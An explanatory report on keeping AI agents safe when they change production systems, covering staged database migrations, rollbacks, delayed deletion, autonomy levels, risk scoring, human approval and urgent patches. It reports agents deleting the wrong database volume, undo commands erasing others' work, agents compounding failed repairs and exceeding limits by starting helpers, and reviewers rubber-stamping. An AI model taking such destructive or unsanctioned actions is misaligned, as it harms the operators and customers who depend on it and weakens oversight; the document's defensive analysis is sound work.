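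Failing stale protects against a file the server can't read, but not against a readable file with a wrong value, such as a 200-millisecond timeout. A server could also go on using last month's list of blocked accounts without anyone noticing, so each server should report which configuration it is running and raise an alarm when that configuration gets too old. The saved copy may also be faulty, as when Azure Front Door saved a faulty configuration as its last known good one, so a server should replace its saved copy only after the new configuration has completed its bake time.

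### A database change, from start to finish

Suppose the shop's orders table has a `total` column, which holds an amount in euros. The shop also wants to sell in Danish kroner, so it needs two columns, `amount` and `currency`.

An agent could do this with one command that renames `total` and adds `currency`. If all 1,000 checkout machines share one database, every machine running the old code would fail at once, because that code would query a column that no longer existed. A canary would not help, because it limits only which machines get the new code, while all of them use the new table.

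The safer method keeps the database usable by both the old and the new code until the shop no longer needs the old code:

| Step | Change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add `amount` and `currency`, and allow them to be empty | Remove the empty columns |
| 2 | Release code, in waves, that writes to all three columns but reads only `total` | Return to the old code |
| 3 | Copy existing orders into the new columns in small batches, filling only empty fields | Stop, and empty the new columns |
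| 4 | Turn on a switch that makes the code read the new columns while it still writes to all three | Turn the switch off |
| 5 | Allow `total` to be empty, then release code that no longer writes to it | Copy recent amounts back into `total`, then return to the step 4 code |
| 6 | Delete `total` | Rebuild it from `amount`, or restore it from a backup if the amounts are wrong |

Step 3 has to wait until every machine has the code from step 2. Otherwise machines with the old code would keep adding orders with empty new columns, and the copying would miss some of them. Copying 5 million orders at 1,000 per second takes about 83 minutes. A program then checks that `amount` equals `total` in every order and that every currency is the euro. Any mismatch pauses the change.

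If the shop returns to the old code after step 2, it should empty the new columns before trying again. The old code may have corrected an order's `total` without updating its `amount`, and step 3 would skip that order because `amount` already had a value.

Up to step 4, `total` is complete and any earlier version of the checkout still works. After step 5, undoing the change takes extra work. The first sale in kroner makes it even harder, because the old code cannot record 500 kroner and would treat a bare 500 as euros. The shop should therefore run step 5 for a week or two before it accepts kroner.

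A forgotten program, such as a monthly sales report, may still read `total`. Before step 6, the shop can withdraw every program's permission to read the column and wait a little over a month. If the report fails, an engineer can restore the permission in a minute, with the data still in place.

An agent can write all six steps, but it should submit each one as a separate change, and its credential should not allow it to delete columns. Rootly, an incident-management software company, uses a checklist that covers whether a database change is reversible and whether the author has tested it in both directions. The test needs realistic data, because removing `currency` from an empty table always works, while removing it after a week of sales in kroner destroys information.

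### When a rollback removes later fixes

Returning to an old version also removes everything released since. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the requests programmers use to submit code. They consider simple rollbacks highly risky when dozens of changes have arrived in quick succession, because some may be bug fixes or security patches.

Suppose the shop notices a fault six hours after releasing it. Rolling back would also remove about five later changes if the shop makes 20 changes a day, or about 20 if it makes 80. If one change in 20 is a fix the shop can't do without, the chance of losing at least one such fix rises from 23% to 64%.

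A careless undo can also remove the wrong change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent saved a change to a code repository and a colleague then saved another. A command to go back one step removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a similar database test, an agent created a table, someone added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. An undo procedure should check whether anyone has made changes since the agent's and, if so, ask a person before going ahead.

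The shop could build a new version that leaves out only the faulty change. This works if no later change depends on the faulty one, but the new version needs its own canary because nobody has run that combination of changes before. Google's engineers instead favour switches that turn off one feature and "fix-forward", in which an AI writes and releases a targeted repair, but they give no failure rates for either method.

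Turning off a change with a switch is faster than repairing it. If the mistaken timeout were live everywhere, a switch that took effect within a minute would limit the loss to about 2,000 failed payments, while a repair that took 40 minutes to write, test and try on a canary would allow about 80,000. But someone has to build the switch before the fault appears, and flipping it is a configuration change with its own risks. Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025 involved a control flag in its global configuration system, and the code that failed was written as if a certain object would always exist.

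Switches also accumulate. Ten of them have 1,024 possible combinations, most of which nobody will test. The code that runs when a switch is off can also stop working. If the shop turned off the switch from step 4 after completing step 5, the checkout would look for recent order totals in a column that no longer received them. Each switch should have an owner and a removal date, and the shop should test both positions for as long as the switch exists.

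A forward fix keeps the later changes and can repair stored data, which a switch can't do. Its main risk is that it is new code written in a hurry. If the same model wrote the fault, it may repeat the assumption that caused it, and people will be tempted to skip the canary because customers are waiting. In most cases the shop should first stop the harm, with a switch or by removing the one faulty change. It can then let an agent write a repair without rushing and release it through the usual waves.

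### Deletions and other actions with no small version

Some irreversible actions can still start small. For example, an agent can send an email to 50 customers before sending it to 50,000. Deleting a database volume can't be staged this way because the first step removes everything, so it needs some other protection.

**Delay.** When PocketOS lost its database, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions covered requests from its dashboard but not from its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer affected by this gap reported deleting the wrong volume on April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as Railway's documentation warned. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced the same 48-hour delay for API requests, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays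 the deletion of backups as well.

Whether deletion is delayed by default matters as much as how long the delay is. In a post on how Railway built delayed deletion, Abdelwahab describes a function that deletes immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details, such as which user made it. It would be safer to delay by default, even when details are missing, and to allow immediate deletion only with a special permission that no agent has.

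Forty-eight hours is also short. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, the time to restore it runs out at 5 p.m. on Sunday, perhaps before anyone is back at work. The service should lose access to the volume immediately, even though the data remain, so that a mistaken deletion causes errors people will notice while they can still reverse it.

The shop can rehearse the deletion on a copy by restoring last night's backup in a separate account, having the agent delete the copy's volume, and seeing what stops working. This also proves that the backup can be restored. But it does not test whether the agent has chosen the right target, and the wrong target was the problem for both PocketOS and the customer in the support thread.

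A second approver is the better protection against a wrong target, provided the approver sees facts and not only the agent's description of them. An ordinary program, not the agent, should show the volume's name, its environment, its size and when anything last wrote to it. If the agent calls a volume unused but a customer's order was written to it ten seconds ago, the approver can see the mistake. The approval should apply to that one volume and expire within minutes.

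**Backups the agent cannot reach.** Backups in a separate account are even safer if the storage service refuses to delete them before a fixed date, even for an administrator. The shop also has to keep them long enough. According to *Backups*, Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent corrupted some orders and the shop noticed ten days later, every daily backup would contain the corruption. The newest clean copy would be a weekly one, up to seven days older than the mistake, and the shop would have to combine it with the good orders received since.

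None of these measures can take back information that has left the company. The shop can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless, but it can't change its customers' home addresses. It can hold all messages written by an agent in a queue for ten minutes before sending them, so that anyone can cancel them in that time.

### Agents that undo their own failed actions

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services, using separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, try a repair and undo the repair if it fails. Under a rule called Transactional No-Regression, no completed attempt may leave the service in a worse state than before.

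STRATUS measures the severity of a state as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It records the current state before a repair, and the repair agent can then run up to 20 commands. If severity is higher afterwards, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order. Otherwise, it keeps the result. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a faulty machine, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

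The researchers tested STRATUS on simulated cloud services with deliberate faults, using 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark and 18 from ITBench. With GPT-4o, it solved nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, compared with six for the next best agent. It also solved nine of the 18 ITBench problems (50%), where the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing parts. Restarting cleared the artificial faults, but it usually wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

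The best evidence for undo comes from a comparison on the 13 AIOpsLab problems. The STRATUS agent solved two with a single attempt, three when it could retry but had to continue from the state the last attempt left behind, and nine when it could undo its changes before each retry. It was also slower, averaging about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the next best agent.

The rule holds only under three assumptions:

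- **Only one agent changes the system at a time.** STRATUS enforces this among its own agents, but a real company has other people and programs making changes, and an undo could overwrite their work.
- **Undo restores the earlier state exactly.** STRATUS blocks actions that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. The researchers concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that perfect undo is hard where applications keep their own data or deal with outside services.
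- **Each attempt is short.** The limit of 20 commands restricts how long a bad attempt can last, though customers still experience the rise in severity while it does.

The severity score can also miss data loss. An agent that deleted last year's orders might trigger no alerts and leave every machine healthy, so the score would not rise. The no-regression rule wouldn't detect that kind of harm, so preventing it depends on blocking deletions.

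*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent working in a controlled space return both its files and its working memory to an earlier point, while keeping a note of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the memory but not the files lowered success to 43.9%, below the rate with no rewinding, presumably because the agent's memory no longer matched the files. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, which include most of the ways an agent changes production.

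*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover from failures involving outside services. In the main experiment, a request succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so an agent that simply retries may charge a customer twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost and the agent simply retried, it recovered in only 21% of the cases it could otherwise complete, and 66% of all its trials produced a duplicate effect.

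The remedy was mostly in the services, which can recognise and ignore a repeated request if each request carries a unique label. Labels helped little when only some services checked them, but when all did, Gemini and a second commercial model, GLM-5.2, together recovered in 97% of cases. *UndoBench* calculates each label from the content of the request, which could fail if the agent words its second attempt differently. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that agents reword requests after a restore, so that a payment goes out again as a new request. The shop should assign the label when the task begins and store it outside the agent's memory. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

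Interruptions halfway through a change were harder to recover from. In four multi-step tasks, retries and labels never led to a recovery. Checking the system's state before retrying recovered a cloud deployment, but not a half-finished database change, a file upload or a code repository task. This is a good reason to make database changes in steps that each leave a working system, as in the shop's change, where an agent that stops between steps 2 and 3 leaves nothing to repair.

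Other researchers try to avoid the need for recovery. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a repair system for cloud services in which agents can propose only seven types of action, and an ordinary program checks each proposal before carrying it out. An operator could realistically write and test an undo for each of the seven. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to reverse each action and refuses the action if it finds none that is good enough. On simulated customer-service tasks, this raised the average score in eight of 18 combinations of model and subject, mostly for weaker models. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model on the airline tasks without the check, did worse in all three subjects with it. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the refusals may have prevented some damage. But many useful actions have no exact reverse,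 so an agent needs a way to ask a person for permission when the program refuses one.

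## Deciding how much an agent may change on its own

An operator can let an agent make some changes alone and send the rest to a person for approval. With no approval step, the agent can do as much harm as its access allows, but it saves little time if a person has to approve every change. The operator has to decide which changes need approval, and how much evidence justifies giving the agent more freedom.

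### Google's five levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide the handling of a production fault into five jobs and define each level by who does them:

| Level | Noticing the fault | Investigating | Approving a repair | Carrying it out | Managing a complex incident to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
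| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Suppose the online shop's payments start failing at 2 a.m. because of the 200-millisecond timeout. At L1 the agent tells the engineer on call that a recent edit is the likely cause, and the engineer restores the old value. At L2 the agent prepares the repair and the engineer approves it. At L3 the agent restores the old value on its own, provided the shop has cleared this kind of repair in advance, and the engineer reads about it in the morning. At L4, if the old value didn't help, the agent could try other repairs, checking the result of each, until payments recovered.

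Agents can be useful without changing anything. Google found in a controlled comparison that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%. The reduction was about 44% for incidents covered by its AI-built dashboards, and in both cases a person still chose the repair.

### What an agent must show to move up

Moving from L0 to L1 requires little more than working tools that engineers use, because a wrong diagnosis changes nothing by itself. For L2, Google needs confidence that the agent proposes correct repairs, and a safe way to carry them out. L3 is much harder to reach because nobody checks the repair beforehand, so the agent must have a sustained, statistically significant record of choosing the right repair in a narrow, well-defined kind of incident. For L4, it must also handle incidents that no single prepared repair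 can fix.

Google measures this record against past incidents. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests a description of the repair that worked, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. These human-checked answers are the "Golden" data. Google labels many more incidents automatically and uses the Golden data to estimate the error in the automatic labels. If an agent matched the automatic label in 96 of 100 incidents, but experts found four of those 96 labels wrong, the agent would have been right 92 times.

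The method depends on engineers reading the suggestions carefully. If an engineer accepts a wrong description, the error enters the data that will later be used to test the agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also don't publish a pass mark, so another company that copies the method has to set its own.

AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to production alerts, works at two levels of autonomy. It repairs minor incidents on its own (L3) but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations (L2). After a repair it waits for a set period, and if the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and chooses another repair. If it can't find the cause, or if the incident falls outside its safe limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has found. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google gives no success rate.

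The split shows that an agent can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. The shop could let the agent restart one stuck machine without approval but require approval before it restarts a hundred.

### A separate service to carry out the repair

AI Operator cannot change production directly. It chooses from a list of permitted repairs and sends its request to the actuation service, which plans each repair and does a dry run before carrying it out.

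Google also requires checks on capacity and on the rate of changes. Suppose an agent asks to restart 200 of the shop's 1,000 checkout machines at once. The remaining 800 are enough at 3 a.m., when the shop needs only 400. At 8 p.m. it needs 900, so the service should refuse. It should also refuse a request that seems harmless on its own but would exceed a shared limit. If the shop allowed 250 restarts an hour and another agent had just made 100, the next 200 would have to wait.

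If an agent asks to act at L3 but the service detects a high risk score or something abnormal in production, it automatically downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. This is safer than letting the agent judge when it needs help. But a large outage could make every request look risky at once, sending engineers dozens of approval requests when they are busiest. The shop should decide beforehand which requests the service would refuse in that situation.

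After acting, the service checks whether the repair worked. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action under way, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere, which lets agents continue only with approval.

A pause can leave work half done. If the shop stopped a restart after 120 of 200 machines had shut down, someone would still have to bring those 120 back up. Guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency for government agencies therefore pairs kill switches with rollback and a return to the last known safe state. The pause button must also work during a production outage, so it should not depend on the systems the agents repair.

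In a companion post to the Google paper, Malesevic and Heiser (2026) list principles for these agents, including an automated or manual backup for each agent and contingency plans for AI failures. The shop could rehearse by pressing the button on a quiet morning and handling its alerts by hand for an hour.

### GuardedAct's score for each repair

GuardedAct, which Cai, Yu and colleagues described in September 2026, calculates risk with a formula that other teams can examine, whereas Google does not explain its method. A language model proposes five types of repair: restarting a service, draining it (moving its traffic away), shifting traffic, limiting requests and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a simplified copy of the system that replays the last five minutes of measurements. It follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds through services up to three connections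 away.

A service counts as degraded while its error rate is more than five percentage points above normal or its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before. GuardedAct then calculates:

**blast radius = sum over affected services of (traffic weight × share of the minute degraded)**

Suppose a repair would degrade the shop's checkout, with a weight of 0.4, for half the minute and its receipts service, with a weight of 0.1, for 30% of it. The blast radius is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.23. The second formula combines this with a reversibility score from 0 to 1, which the researchers set for each type of repair using 30 past recoveries:

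**rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ maximum) × (1 − reversibility)**

A repair runs automatically if its confidence reaches a threshold, 0.6 by default, and otherwise goes to a person. The confidence calculation divides the repair's blast radius by the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the current incident. If that maximum is 0.5, a restart with a blast radius of 0.23 has a ratio of 0.46. Its confidence is 1 − 0.46 × 0.90, or about 0.59, so it goes to a person. A configuration rollback with the same blast radius has a confidence of 1 − 0.46 × 0.10, or about 0.95, so it runs automatically.

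| Repair | Reversibility | Score in this example | Result | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.59 | Goes to a person | 0.10 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.63 | Runs | 0.20 |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 0.68 | Runs | 0.30 |
| Limit requests | 0.45 | 0.75 | Runs | 0.45 |
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 0.95 | Runs | 0.90 |

The blast radius can never exceed the maximum, so no repair can score below its own reversibility, as the last column shows. This is a weakness because a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.9 and runs automatically, even if the simulation predicts that it will degrade every service the shop has. Rollbacks can do real damage, for example when the saved configuration is faulty, as it was at Azure Front Door.

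Another problem is that the maximum depends on what else the model proposes. If the model added a repair with a blast radius of 0.9, the restart's score would rise from 0.59 to 0.77 and the restart would run, even though it was no safer than before. When every proposal is bad, the less bad ones can still pass. The shop could correct both faults by setting a fixed limit on blast radius that applies regardless of the reversibility score. GuardedAct already labels each repair's risk as low, medium or high by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but it doesn't use the label to decide whether to run the repair.

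The researchers tested the system on a sample social-network application with 30 running components. They introduced five kinds of fault 100 times each, for 500 trials. Collateral damage is the share of previously healthy services that a repair degraded:

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% |
| Fixed rules written by people | 66.0% | 19.8% |
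| Language model limited to the five repairs | 78.0% | 14.2% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from limiting the model to five kinds of repair, a limit that is much easier to copy than the simulation. GuardedAct also sent 35% of its repairs to a person for review. The paper does not explain who reviewed them or how long the reviews took, but the average recovery took only 61 seconds, so real approvals would probably make recovery slower.

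Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold to 0.3, which sends only 5% of repairs to people, raised recovery to 94%, but removing the threshold reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. So few reviewed repairs are unlikely to have made so large a difference. The tests also used one small application and a GPT-4-level model. The simulation measures speed and errors for one minute, so it would not detect deleted orders.

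### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the shop's agent has made 300 changes without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean changes are good evidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but they don't rule out a rate just below that. At 80 changes a day, such a rate would still mean nearly one failure a day.

| Record | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
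|---|---|
| 30 changes, no failures | 10% |
| 300 changes, no failures | 1% |
| 300 changes, one failure | 1.6% |
| 300 changes, two failures | 2.1% |
| 3,000 changes, no failures | 0.1% |

A clean record is even weaker evidence about rare disasters. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 changes, on average, has a 97% chance of making its first 300 without deleting one. The shop can't wait for enough evidence about such rare failures, so it should require approval for irreversible actions or block the agent from taking them, however good its record is.

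At L2 an engineer may reject or correct the agent's worst proposals, so a clean record in production reflects the work of both and doesn't show what will happen when the engineer stops checking. The shop should therefore score each proposal as the agent first submitted it and count every necessary correction as a failure. It should also count one edit copied to ten cells as one change, because the ten results are not independent.

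An agent with more freedom can usually affect more customers at once, which raises the standard again. Suppose the agent can change one cell, which serves 2% of customers, and has shown a failure rate below 1%. If it could change ten cells at once, each failure would do ten times as much harm. Keeping the expected harm the same would require a failure rate below 0.1%, and demonstrating that takes about 3,000 changes without a failure.

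### When the scope or the model changes

The calculation assumes that future changes resemble past ones. Three hundred clean changes in cell 7 may all have involved newer machines and customers who pay in euros. Another cell may have older machines, a much larger business customer or a sales report that uses an old column. The agent's failure rate there could be ten times as high and still be consistent with its record.

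The shop could widen the agent's scope in steps, and choose each new cell partly for how it differs from the earlier ones:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read data and suggest causes | Engineers' own diagnoses agree with the agent's |
| 2 | Prepare changes for a person to approve | 300 proposals that needed no correction |
| 3 | Make reversible changes in one cell | 300 clean changes, some at the evening peak |
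| 4 | Make reversible changes in any cell, one at a time | 3,000 clean changes in a mix of cells before any change to several cells at once |

These numbers are starting points for reversible changes. An organization that makes few changes may never reach stage 4 and would gain little from it.

A new model needs its own evidence because it can behave very differently from the old one. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its security incidents, two newer models took seriously harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5, but a company can't assume that every update will improve an agent's behavior on the company's tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend testing how agents behave when their model, tools or access change, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce their autonomy.

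The shop should therefore record which model made each change and return a new model to stage 2. Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents, and the shop could likewise test a new model on 300 past incidents before it touches production. This would show whether the model chooses the right repair, but not how it reacts when a live system responds unexpectedly. The shop could also run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks, compare their proposals and let only the old one act.

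An agent that gets a new tool or credential should also be allowed to change less on its own, but perhaps only in tasks that use the new access. If it gains permission to edit web domains, its record with payment settings still counts.

### Limits across all agents

A limit on each agent does not limit the total. If ten agents may each change one cell, together they can change ten cells, which hold 20% of the shop's customers. Agents can also start other agents, as AI Operator does for deeper analysis. If each new agent received its own allowance, an agent could exceed its limit by delegating.

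The actuation service should therefore hold one allowance for all agents. Before changing a cell, an agent would have to reserve it, and the service would refuse if another change was still in its bake time. Helpers would draw on the allowance of the agent that started them. The service must check the limit and make the reservation in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both see the last free place and take it.

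A limit on simultaneous changes isn't enough either. An agent that changes one cell at a time, every ten minutes, can reach all 50 in under eight and a half hours without exceeding a limit of one. The shop could add a second limit on how many cells agents have changed in the past day, and require a person's approval to raise it. It should also reserve part of the total for engineers, so that agents can't use up the whole allowance just before an emergency.

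Agents also need a shared limit on how much human attention they use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which many agents together produce more activity than people can review, and reviews become reflexive. If ten agents each request six approvals an hour and an engineer needs three minutes for each, the engineer can handle 20 of the 60. The other 40 should wait, because approving them automatically when nobody answers would let changes through without review.

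### Whether human approval works

According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon responded to its March 2026 outages by having senior engineers approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, although Amazon denies this. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports, citing internal documents, that Amazon would also add "controlled friction" for 90 days to changes in about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments.

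The sign-off rule selects changes by who made them and with what tool, while the reset selects them by what they could damage. Potential damage is the better criterion, since a fault in payments does the same harm whoever wrote it. A sign-off rule can also produce more work than its reviewers can do. If a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each make ten AI-assisted changes a day, reviewing each change for six minutes takes eight hours.

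Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that as agents write more code, reviewing it line by line leads to fatigue and "rubber-stamping". They want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies instead, before an agent writes the code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that screens each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

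Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped little. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study may underestimate careful engineers, because the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automatic check the default. But its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of individual requests, though most of those are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, even if many rejections are about preference rather than safety. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

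Review can fail because the reviewer doesn't see what a change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script could contain anything. At the shop, an approval request should show the result of the dry run, such as "changes one setting on 1,000 machines; last order received 10 seconds ago".

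The other remedy is to ask people to review fewer changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its response to a US government consultation, argued for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions. If the shop sent 35% of its 80 daily changes to a person, as GuardedAct did with its repairs, a reviewer who took ten minutes over each would need almost five hours. If it sent only irreversible changes and those that affect several cells, the reviewer might get four a day and have time to check each one properly.

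The shop can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. With one planted request a week, the shop would have about 25 results after six months, enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 80% from reviewers who catch 20%. The actuation service must recognise a planted request and discard it even if someone approves it. The paper also recommends against using reviewers who benefit from approval, which would rule out the engineer waiting for the new checkout page.

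### Government guidance from 2026

Governments have published advice on these questions but few numbers. In their May 2026 guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to expand their access and independence in phases. They say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. GuardedAct only partly meets this standard, because the operator sets the threshold but the model's own list of proposals affects which repairs pass it.

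The guide leaves operators to decide how much evidence justifies each expansion. Read literally, it is stricter than Google's practice, which lets AI Operator handle critical operations with approval. But the agencies also describe approval steps for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some agents to propose such actions.

The guide recommends approval by several agents for moderate risks, and by several agents and a person for high risks. Approval by three copies of one model would add little, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

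In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the cyber centre's parent agency, again advised starting with lower-risk uses. Singapore had issued a framework in January under which organisations should limit agents' autonomy and access in advance and define checkpoints that require human approval, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The regulator also warned that people may place too much trust in systems that have been reliable, according to Fintech News Singapore. A team that gives an agent more autonomy after 300 changes without a failure faces this risk, since its engineers will be least alert when the first failure comes.

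### Agents as first responders

The hardest case for these limits is an outage in progress, when waiting for approval also harms customers. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence ready. Teams now set their alarms to ignore small problems, he says, because waking an engineer is so disruptive. Agents can look into far more alarms than engineers can, so a team could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty and notice, for example, that its slowest requests had become 3% slower. Tane also thinks that agents write code so fast that teams are now limited by how quickly people can investigate faults.

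Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that is already the first to respond to failures in the company's build and test systems. When an engineer reported at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests weren't running, the agent found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. But mistakes in such systems mainly delay engineers, so the example is less useful for judging agents that repair live services.

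Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about a complex one where they don't recognise that they can't fix it and make it worse before any engineer joins. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agents' failed repairs and the agents' own behaviour, perhaps while the agents kept making changes. Hochstein doubts that better models will solve this, because he expects their behaviour to become more complex and harder to predict. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who is also concerned that agents can compound one wrong decision with further actions.

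The disagreement is mainly about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond its ability. Tane assumes that it usually can but offers no data, and he is building a company that depends on the answer. Hochstein has no example of his scenario in a live service, but the STRATUS tests give his worry some support. In those tests, an agent that undid each failed attempt before retrying solved far more problems than one that retried from the state the failed attempt had left.

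An operator can get much of what Tane wants without relying on the agent's judgement. The shop could let an agent investigate every alert but allow it only one repair attempt. If the alert didn't clear, the service would undo the repair, suspend the agent's permission to make changes and page an engineer. If each attempt took 15 minutes, including the wait to see whether it worked, an engineer would join after 15 minutes instead of after 45 with three attempts. AI Operator has safe limits and a stop button, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention no maximum number of attempts.

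Tane's advice on how to begin is more cautious than his conclusion. He suggests choosing the noisiest alert, giving an agent read-only access and comparing its diagnoses with the engineers' for two weeks. Hochstein's scenario can't arise at that stage, because the agent has no permission to change anything. But even if the agent diagnosed one familiar alert correctly for two weeks, the shop would learn almost nothing about how it would handle a rare and complicated outage.

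## Urgent changes and security patches

While a security patch waits out its bake time, attackers can exploit the known flaw it fixes. But an untested patch can cause an outage. CrowdStrike used its unstaged content files to respond quickly to new attacks, and Cloudflare's second outage of late 2025 also began with an effort to protect customers.

### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

That week, researchers had disclosed a critical flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of each request in memory and searches it for attacks. The limit was 128 kilobytes, but sites built with Next.js, which is often used with React, accept 1 megabyte by default. Cloudflare began raising its limit to match.

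Cloudflare's engineers were releasing the new limit gradually when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. The company was already reviewing that system because of the November 18 outage (Cloudflare, 2025).

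They used a "killswitch", a control flag that staff had often used to stop a misbehaving firewall rule. The testing tool relied on a rule that ran another set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the killswitch to a rule of that type. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for its results, found none, and stopped with an error. The bug had been in the code for years.

Requests failed for sites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its standard firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, engineers began the reversal at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. Of the outage's 25 minutes, 21 passed between the alerts and the start of the reversal.

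The urgent change went through the gradual rollout system, but a minor side task caused the outage. Testing that task in a canary for a few minutes would have delayed the React protection slightly, if at all, and would have exposed the error as long as the canary included one of the affected sites. An emergency exemption should therefore cover one named change, and anything else engineers or agents do during the emergency should go through the normal rollout process.

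### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One flaw arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, which could leave half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid.

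The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses. This made both the flaws and a bad fix dangerous. A developer first saw signs of the memory flaw in 2024. Each possible repair risked breaking existing software, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to many extensions. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, the security team could not agree on a repair, and the work stalled for months.

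On August 11, 2026, following AI-assisted research, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. The repair then became the top priority for the PHP Foundation's security staff. The maintainers planned to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*.

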